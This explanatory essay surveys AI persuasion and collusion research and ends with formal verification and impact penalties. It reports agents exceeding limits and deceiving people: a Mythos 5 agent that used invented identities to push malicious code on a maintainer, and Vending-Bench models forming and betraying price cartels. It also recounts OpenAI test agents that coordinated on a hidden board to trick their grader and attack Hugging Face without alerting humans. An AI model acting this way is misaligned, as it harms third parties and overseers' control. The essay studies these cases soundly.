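Of the rhetorical strategies, packing the conversation with facts, or things that looked like facts, helped most. Telling a model to do this made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. It also made the claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right with these instructions, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

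Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average and never more than one. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the prosecutor gains a lot from knowing his judge. However, the researchers gave the models people's demographic details, political views and reasons for their opinions, but not a measure of what it would take to change a decision.

### Against expert humans

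In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared similar models with talented or professional human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

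| Persuader | Average rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to the debaters' own pace, with about 55 words a message instead of 294 and a delay of about 92 seconds, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

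This is a rare direct test of a limit on an agent's output. The cap cut the words per message by about 80 per cent but the effect by only about 30 per cent, from roughly 14 points to roughly 10. The sample budget in Ye and Tan's contracts is 100,000 tokens. At four tokens for every three words, and counting only what the AI writes, that covers about 40 conversations with long messages or about 210 with short ones. In total, the conversations with long messages would move opinions by about 550 points and those with short messages by about 2,000. An agent under a token cap would therefore change opinions more by keeping its messages short and talking to more people.

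The agent would have to find those people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they concede that this is hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also note that the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that the AI might not be more persuasive than people the participants already know and trust.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

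### Did listeners' goals make a difference?

If gain depends on the responders' goals, the same conversation should move some people much further than others. People's prior views clearly affected how far they moved. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed and 9.4 overall. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards the position. Part of the difference arises because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. The AI's lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

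However, prior views are not goals, and neither study varied what listeners stood to gain or lose. A direct test of the argument could compare how landlords and tenants respond to the same case for rent control, or pay people for reaching an accurate opinion. Without such a test, the opinion data support the argument only indirectly.

A sceptic could use the data to argue against the claim that an agent's effect depends on the goals of those who react to it. Of 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, only prior attitude and knowledge reliably changed the AI's lead over humans. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups and on all ten issues, where it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The largest lead on an issue was therefore about three times the smallest, whereas small changes among the ten stallholders changed the effect by factors of ten or a hundred.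 The sceptic might reasonably conclude that one political conversation with a paid stranger has a fairly stable average effect.

But people don't have to give anything up to state an opinion in a survey, whichever opinion they state. Their goals ought to matter more when they do.

### Opinions and actions

There is less evidence on actions, and it is newer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who finished signing, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with an AI conversation about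 a neutral subject.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on people's opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on whether they signed a petition, with a correlation of 0.05. The fact-heavy strategy was one of the best for changing minds but had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7 points. An auditor who measured only opinions could therefore identify the wrong agent as dangerous.

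In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while actions changed mostly among those who already had. Of all the results in these experiments, this is the closest to what the argument predicts. The judge's threshold may explain the difference. If a person signs only when her support reaches 50, an opponent who moves from 20 to 35 still won't sign, while a sympathiser who moves from 48 to 52 will, even though her opinion changed much less. The researchers point to the distinction in political science between persuading people and mobilising them. Under either explanation, an agent that wants action can get more of it from an audience that already shares its aim.

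The effects also look smaller when the action takes more money or effort, although the scales differ. In the first experiment the conversation raised donations by 4.9 per cent of a small bonus, and by 12 pence when the bonus was £2 to £4. In a tedious task where participants could click up to 100 times to raise money, it added 2.3 clicks, and that result depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

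Persuasion can sometimes get people to give more money. For the last of the 2026 experiments against experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, each of 2,888 participants, including a control group, could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity had still received the first donations. Since a payment or a signature usually stands even if the person's opinion later drifts back, a brief effect on beliefs may be enough for a lasting effect on the world.

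The test was limited to one charity, one firm and a pound that participants had only just received. It didn't vary the stakes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the AI would do as well with large gifts or with votes. The three studies also come from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a separate group at Princeton had 2,012 people each choose an e-book to keep. When a chat agent argued for sponsored books without labelling them as sponsored, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using an ordinary search page. Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between those the agent had persuaded and those who had chosen from the search page. So the agent had a large effect on which free book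 people took, but no detectable effect on whether they would give up a dollar for it. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash, which shows that a better alternative can easily outweigh a preference this mild.

When the researchers in the same experiment told the agent to hide its intentions, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent, still nearly double the rate with the search page. Only 14.6 per cent reported any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent when the agent did not try to hide its intentions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5 per cent of the participants whom the agent had tried to persuade switched from keeping their book to taking the dollar. In the political experiments, listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation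 of 0.05). The ceiling that protects a rational judge may therefore not protect ordinary people, because it depends on the judge knowing how the speaker selects the evidence.

### The maintainer who refused

Some responders do look closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity puzzle inside a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the simulation.

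In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose changes and a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its change. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

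Compared with making no attempt, the agent's persuasion had no effect on the project's code. The agent spent days on the effort and invented supporters, while the maintainer only had to say no. A maintainer who wants the software to be safe has nothing to gain from a harmful change, and is like a judge with a very high threshold. More supporters don't help if the decision depends on what the code does. A maintainer who mainly wanted to clear a backlog or please enthusiastic users might have responded quite differently to the same messages.

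Maintainers needed scrutiny as well as good intentions, because one who believed the code was harmless would have had every reason to accept it. AISI credits human vigilance and says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe the puzzle had no legitimate solution. The account rests on AISI's own investigation, as the institute declined Scientific American's interview requests.

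One refusal is also weak evidence about the largest effect the agent could have had. An agent can invent identities with almost no effort, and if one maintainer refuses, it can approach another. If each of 100 maintainers independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

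## When do AI agents join forces or collude?

An agent that can approach a hundred maintainers can also approach a hundred other AI agents, and some of them may have more to gain by agreeing. But a partner who agrees can later back out. Economists worked out when partners stay together by studying cartels, groups of sellers who keep prices high instead of competing.

Suppose two ice-cream sellers on the promenade agree on a high price, which earns each C = 10 a week. If one quietly charges a little less, she takes most of the other's customers and earns D = 24 that week. The other seller then abandons the agreement for good, and from the next week competition reduces their earnings to N = 2 each per week.

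Write δ for a seller's patience, a number between 0 and 1. A euro next week is worth δ euros to her today, a euro the week after is worth δ², and so on. Keeping to the agreement is then worth C/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). She does at least as well by keeping to it if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Here the threshold is 14/22, or about 0.64. A seller with δ = 0.7 keeps to the agreement and a seller with δ = 0.6 breaks it. Now suppose both have small freezers, so that an undercutter can't serve all the customers she attracts and D is only 14. The threshold falls to 4/12, or about 0.33, and the seller with δ = 0.6 keeps to the agreement too, although she is no more patient than before.

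An agent's proposal to form a cartel can be the same in all these cases, yet raise prices for months or for only a few days, depending on its partners' payoffs and patience. The cartel lasts only if every member's payoffs and patience favor staying in it. The threat of a price war holds the cartel together, and it costs the members nothing as long as it works, because the price war never happens.

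Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this condition for a market with two sellers and extend it to sellers who can't always see each other's prices. If a seller's rival notices an undercut with probability ρ, she needs

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

When the rival notices only half the time, the first threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.78. An agent that wanted to maintain a cartel could therefore help its partners watch one another.

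Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a cartel, since competing every week is also an equilibrium. As with Anna and Ben, the same payoffs allow two different outcomes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory identifies which outcomes can last but not which one a particular pair of programs will reach. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

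### Pricing programs that cannot talk

Most of this work starts from an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published in 2020. In a simulated market, they let pricing programs compete that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and estimates how much profit each one brings, now and later. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages. They eventually settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several periods, then gradually returned to the old level.

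Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and a competitor can easily exploit a program that uses it. Later work found that the high prices depended on details such as how often the programs experimented and whether both used the same method.

Language models avoid the problem of training because they are already trained and can handle many kinds of task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents built on GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote a note to itself and set a price. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation or that another program was setting the rival's price.

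Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the set that stressed profit a second time, total profits came close to what a single monopolist would have earned. With the set that mentioned instead that a lower price usually sells more, prices were markedly lower. Yet when the researchers asked, agents with the profit instructions also answered that lower prices sell more.

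The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against price wars and let it set its price again. Its price rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Agents with the profit instructions also reacted more strongly to each other. For each dollar the rival's price fell, their next price was about 10 cents lower, compared with 2 cents for the other agents.

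GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results hold with GPT-5.2. Their market is still very simple, and they studied only one fixed length of time. In a related 2024 experiment, which *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate, language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms divided the markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

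### The same agent with different partners

Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with different partners. They based their agents on a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's patience in its instructions, with δ = 0.95 for a patient agent and δ = 0 for one that cared only about the current period. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level for each pairing.

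| Partner of the patient agent | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Another patient agent | 22 per cent |
| A patient agent running on a smaller model | 21 per cent |
| An agent with δ = 0 | 10 per cent |
| A Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8 per cent |
| An agent with different access to past prices | 7 per cent |
| A Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2 per cent |

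The persuasion experiments lacked this kind of comparison. Between the first and third rows, the researchers changed only the partner's goal, and the rise in prices more than halved. Two agents with δ = 0 didn't raise prices at all. An engineer who had tested the patient agent only against a Q-learning program would have badly underestimated how much it could raise prices alongside a copy of itself.

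The cartel condition predicts the direction of these results better than their size. A seller with δ = 0 should always undercut, so a patient agent paired with one should end up at the competitive price, but the price was 10 per cent higher. In this market, a patience of about 0.26 is enough to sustain a price of $1.80, even if an undercutter picks the most profitable price. At a patience of 0.95, the condition would hold even if rivals noticed only 2 per cent of undercuts, so it doesn't easily explain why unequal access to past prices had such a large effect. Keppo and colleagues say they used the model only to decide what to vary, and don't claim it describes how the agents reason.

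Larger groups generally found it harder to cooperate, although three patient agents reached a higher price than two, at 36 per cent above the two-seller competitive level. Four agents reached 11 per cent above that level and five only 3 per cent. In theory, larger groups need more patience to keep prices high. If an undercutter takes the whole market and a price war leaves no profit, n sellers need a patience of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two and 0.8 for five. These agents were more patient than that, so the larger groups probably failed for other reasons, such as the difficulty of working out what four other sellers are doing.

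Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. That was long enough to show that the agents had settled, but it doesn't show how long they would have gone without undercutting each other.

### High prices without a cartel

Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market, in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. They first paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible combinations. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. But two copies of a program called UCB kept prices near the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits, without data on the rival's price, so it can't be punishing the rival for undercutting. High prices alone therefore don't prove that sellers are enforcing an agreement.

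When they then tried language models, the outcome depended on how they connected the model to the market. Agents that saw the full record of prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high against a copy of themselves, but those that saw a summary and revised their plans only every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed different kinds of agent, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it, and both prices could stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm uses a model, as well as the model and its instructions. They avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning.

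Evidence from real markets is limited. In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, cited by Keppo and colleagues, Assad and co-authors found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. This fits the idea that a program's effect depends on those it interacts with, although stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins.

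### Vending machines that can send email

The agents in these experiments couldn't recruit anyone because they had no way to make an offer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has a simulation in which agents can make offers to each other. In the original version, Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

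Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 played the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and organised a cartel. According to Inc., it told one rival that another was already coordinating with it. Such a message offers no payment but changes what the rival expects others to do, as the rumour did for Anna and Ben. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model fixed the price of bottled water with one competitor, while Claude World says it recruited all three. This is a single episode, and the model's widely reported average of about $8,000 comes from five runs of the version without competitors.

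Andon Labs has since compared models more systematically. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. The next model tested, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*.

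With so few runs, that difference is suggestive at best. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. If the difference is real, replacing a model with its successor can double the number of agents in a market that are willing to join a cartel, even if the rules and prices stay the same.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a customer who depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate his prices. In the terms of the earlier video platform example, it was trying to make his outside option worse.

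### The $2.14 drink

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, the models knew that their competitors were AI systems, but not which model was which, because they had human pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

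Suppose, for illustration, that 90 customers a day want a drink and always buy the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $19.50 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If a permanent price war then wiped out all profit, the threshold for δ would be (57.60 − 19.50)/57.60, or 0.66 per day. If a model's goal was to have the most money by the end of the year, a dollar tomorrow would be worth almost as much to it as a dollar today, so its δ would be far above the threshold and it should have kept its word.

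Sol may have undercut anyway because it could expect the others to agree to a new truce. The condition assumes that cooperation ends for good after the first betrayal, but in the July round it didn't. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 14 broken truces across the round's six runs, 11 by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi. If a price war lasts only a day before the next truce, an undercutter gains $38.10 and loses $19.50, so undercutting is profitable.

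The models may also have had goals other than simply making money. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, quotes the instructions for an earlier Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, under which all but the most profitable agents would be shut down at the end of the year. Under such a rule, an agent that wants to be ahead gains nothing from equal profits. The fixed end date further discourages cooperation. Nobody can punish a betrayal on the last day, so everyone should undercut then, which removes the reason to cooperate on the day before, and so on back to the start.

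Sol's email took almost no effort to send and got two competitors to agree to a price floor, but the cooperation was brief. It collapsed because Sol, which had recruited the others, could do better by leaving. An agent has a harder task when it needs its partners' help for months rather than for an afternoon.

Opus 5 wrote at one point that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products.

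The customers and suppliers in these runs were simulated, and there was no regulator and no human competitors who might complain. Andon Labs also chose the scoring rule and the channels the models could use to talk, and either choice could make cartels more or less common. The runs show that current models can propose, join and betray a cartel without anyone telling them to, but not how often real businesses that use these models would do the same.

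### The message board

AI agents have also cooperated on a much larger scale outside simulated markets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, on a test of cybersecurity skills. Many found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the cooperation grew.

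On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a shared message board and asked for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours, 76. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of their joint projects. On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in it rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, with 533 agents active in that period. In total, about 700 agents joined.

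Each agent had a limited budget for its task, but the board let them combine their budgets. The founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and much more budget left. That agent directed hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Ye and Tan's contracts require an agent that delegates work to take the budget for that work from its own. That rule would not have limited these agents, because OpenAI had already given every recruit its own budget.

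If the founder had not posted its short message, another agent would probably have started a board instead. Another group of agents had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge, and agents in OpenAI's training runs had used similar boards since May. The founder's individual gain may therefore have been small, as with Armstrong's two AI systems, although the agents together had a very large effect. OpenAI also launched further agents on 10 and 11 July, so some of the growth came from new arrivals rather than recruitment.

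### Why the agents joined

The agents had a problem in common. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks in the test may be impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the program they believed would grade them. Wijk and colleagues analysed the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

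| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or access for later use | 66 |
| Curiosity about what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a fresh copy of the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

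Self-interest explains much of this, but not all of it. The board was open to any agent that found it, so an agent could have used the others' discoveries without contributing its own. Cartel members stay loyal because they would lose something by cheating, but a free rider here would have lost nothing. Yet Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. Agents shared findings that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group even though doing so was likely to make them fail.

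The agents' own prospects still seem to have affected whether they helped. Recruiters sought volunteers among agents with little budget left, and pressed some by arguing that those agents had already spoiled their own chances. An agent in that position gave up very little by helping. An agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to such an experiment, and another dropped its own experiment after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit to the group.

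The agents may have been willing to help partly because of their training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though the investigators did not check whether this caused the behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same internal OpenAI model, so an argument that worked on one was likely to work on many.

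Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. A third asked the board whether it should email a real person to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

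The records behind these findings were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal all of its motives.

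The incident fits the argument that an agent's effect depends on the goals of those who react to it. A request for help spread quickly among agents that wanted the same thing as the sender and were inclined to help. It might not have spread among agents with solvable tasks, or among agents that OpenAI had trained to report such messages. But the investigators had no such agents for comparison. They studied only agents that had used the board, most of them copies of one model working on the same test. So they can't tell whether the agents joined because they shared a problem or would have joined almost any large project they came across.

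Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by posting the same messages on a board in a closed simulation, giving half of the agents impossible tasks and the other half solvable ones, and comparing how many in each group join. If 90 per cent of both groups joined, the shared problem would explain very little. If only 10 per cent of the agents with solvable tasks joined, compared with 90 per cent of the others, the same messages would be nine times as effective on agents who shared the problem.

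## What guarantees remain when the responders are strategic?

Engineers who can't predict how other agents will react may still be able to guarantee that the total effect stays within a limit. They could plan for the worst case, rely on the responders' goals, penalise the agent for what others do, or change the responders' situation.

As a test, suppose an agent has a cap of 100 units and divides them equally among the ten stallholders. Each unit directly changes an order by one crate, so the agent directly changes each stallholder's order by 10 crates. Storage space limits the total change in each order to 1,000 crates. The agent's operators want the total change across all ten orders to stay below 500 crates.

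### The worst case

If ten people can each change their orders by at most 1,000 crates, their combined change can't exceed 10,000 crates, even if they panic, collude, believe a false forecast or accept a bribe. To calculate this limit, an inspector needs to know only who might react and how much each of them can do, and can find out both without asking what anybody wants.

The network formula gives a much smaller figure than the worst case of 10,000 crates. If s is 0.05, the direct push of 100 crates grows to 100/(1 − 0.45), or about 182. The worst case is 55 times as large, is far above the operators' limit, and doesn't depend on the agent's budget. Cutting the cap from 100 to 1 reduces the predicted effect to 1.8 crates, but the worst case is still 10,000, because a message that uses little of the budget can start a panic too.

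Computer scientists often model the worst case as a two-player game in which the system tries to keep some property true and the environment tries to make it false. A property that holds against every strategy of the environment will hold whatever real people do, but few useful systems have such properties. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would have to stay in the garage if its designers assumed that all the other drivers were conspiring against it.

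The list of people who might react can also be incomplete. For example, stallholders in the next town might read the same forecast. One OpenAI agent set up a message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used. If each of 1,200 responders could act by up to 1,000, the worst case would total 1.2 million.

Engineers can get a tighter bound by assuming that s stays within some range. The total is at most 357 crates if s never exceeds 0.08, and at most 1,000 if s can reach 0.10. To keep the total below 500, s has to stay below about 0.089. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a related approach for systems with random events, and looks for strategies that still work when the probabilities differ somewhat from those in the model. Such methods cover errors only up to a size that someone has to choose, and a new law or a retrained AI system could change the responders'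 behaviour by more than that.

### Guarantees that depend on goals

Most of the behaviour the worst case allows would be foolish. A stallholder who orders 1,000 crates she can't sell ruins herself. Bruyère and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, argue that people and advanced robots often behave in ways engineers can't model in detail, but that their goals are easier to identify. A system would then need to be safe only when the responders act in line with their goals.

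Rational verification is a way to check this. An engineer describes what each responder can do and wants, and a program works out whether a property holds in the resulting equilibria. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE, a tool that can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every one. For Anna and Ben, "nobody withdraws" holds in one of their two equilibria and fails in the other. A safety case needs the property to hold in every equilibrium, so the bank would fail the check until the government guaranteed the deposits.

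A property can also pass this check simply because the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the agent promises a stallholder one euro if she changes her order in the first week, two euros if she waits until the second, and so on, but nothing if she never changes it. Whichever week she picks, a later one would pay more, so she has no best response and the game has no equilibrium. "Orders stay below 500 in every equilibrium" is then true because there are no equilibria to check, but it doesn't limit what the stallholder will actually do. Brice calls this problem "the temptation of chaos". For games in which players care about their long-run average payoff, he proposes checking the property against the responses that come closest to being rational.

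The guarantees also depend on the choice of equilibrium. Even in a Nash equilibrium, several responders might gain by changing their actions together, as the members of a cartel do. Bruyère and Raskin therefore also study responders who cooperate, and treat them as a single player with several goals. This player picks outcomes in which it could not do better on one goal without doing worse on another.

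### How hard the check is

To run the check, engineers must write the property in a formal language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. When both the property and the responders' goals can be any LTL statement, rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the number of steps can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the problem. For n = 5 that is about four billion steps, and adding one to n squares the number.

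*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem becomes far easier when the goals and properties are simpler. One of the restrictions is to GR(1), a part of LTL whose statements have the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those conditions keep recurring". The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some equilibrium has the property.

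| Responders' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any LTL statement | Any LTL statement | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Any LTL statement | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | Any LTL statement | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of responders is fixed |

A PSPACE problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. Checking an LTL property of an ordinary program, with no strategic responders, is already a PSPACE problem. So if the responders have simple enough goals, their strategic behaviour doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

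GR(1) can't directly express "orders never exceed 500", because it only describes what keeps recurring. But a modeller can add a flag that turns on when orders exceed 500 and never turns off. If the flag is off infinitely often, orders have never exceeded 500.

These results assume that every player can see everything that happens. With more than two players who have only partial information, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Bank customers are in roughly this position when they don't know what other customers are planning.

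Engineers may also want to design a strategy for the agent instead of checking an existing one. In rational synthesis, the agent announces its strategy first, and the engineers look for one that is safe against every rational response. The government's promise to pay 110 to anyone who waits solves a small problem of this kind. Larger problems can be very hard. Bruyère and Raskin study games in which moves have numerical weights and each player wants to reach a target with the lowest total weight. With a single responder, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a safe strategy exists. With two or more, they leave open whether any algorithm can always decide this.

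### When the goals are wrong

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how agents can learn strategies without knowing in advance how their environment works, and tests the method on eight games. Designers still have to supply each agent's objective.

That limitation is serious in the stallholders' case, because knowing that they want to make money isn't enough to determine s, which also depends on how many of one stall's visitors walk past the others. Suppose engineers measure s correctly as 0.05 and prove that the total change is about 182 crates. A new footpath or new ordering software then raises s to 0.11, so the proof, though it contains no error, no longer applies to these stallholders. The total now settles at 100/(1 − 0.99), or 10,000 crates, which is exactly the worst case.

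Bruyère and Raskin's argument is strongest for responders whose goals are simple and slow to change, and weaker for AI agents. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read the agents' recorded reasoning but were still unsure how well it reflected the agents' motives.

### Penalising the agent for what others do

Designers could leave the prediction to the agent by giving it a reason to keep its whole effect small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers a penalty for changing the environment, but notes that an agent penalized for all change would also resist changes that come from elsewhere, including the actions of other agents. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar result from an experiment in a simulated world where new patterns appeared at random. A penalty for departing from the starting state gave the agent a reason to destroy the new patterns.

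A better baseline can remove an agent's incentive to interfere with what people do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for leaving the environment in a state where it could still complete other tasks later. This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since no later task can use the food once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that follows a default course, such as doing nothing, and count only the future tasks that this second agent could also complete. The person would have eaten the food under the default course, so the first agent gains nothing by saving it.

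Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a single certain outcome. Anna and Ben's situation doesn't meet that condition, because the same rumour might lead to a run or to nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also leave open how to choose the default course.

Even with a good baseline, designers have to decide whether the agent is responsible for other people's reactions. At s = 0.05, the total change is 182 crates, of which 100 come from the agent's direct push and 82 from the stallholders' reactions to one another. If the penalty covers all 182, the agent has a reason to suppress the reactions, perhaps by closing the footpath between the stalls or hiding the stallholders' orders from one another. If it covers only the direct 100, the agent can raise s to 0.11, which increases the total change to 10,000 crates without increasing the penalty.

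*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a 2018 forum post, describes a dilemma. A "clingy" agent prevents other people from having effects, while an agent that doesn't count their effects can manipulate them into doing its work. The post suggests that there may be no simple rule that avoids both problems, since such a rule would have to distinguish manipulating someone from merely giving them a choice.

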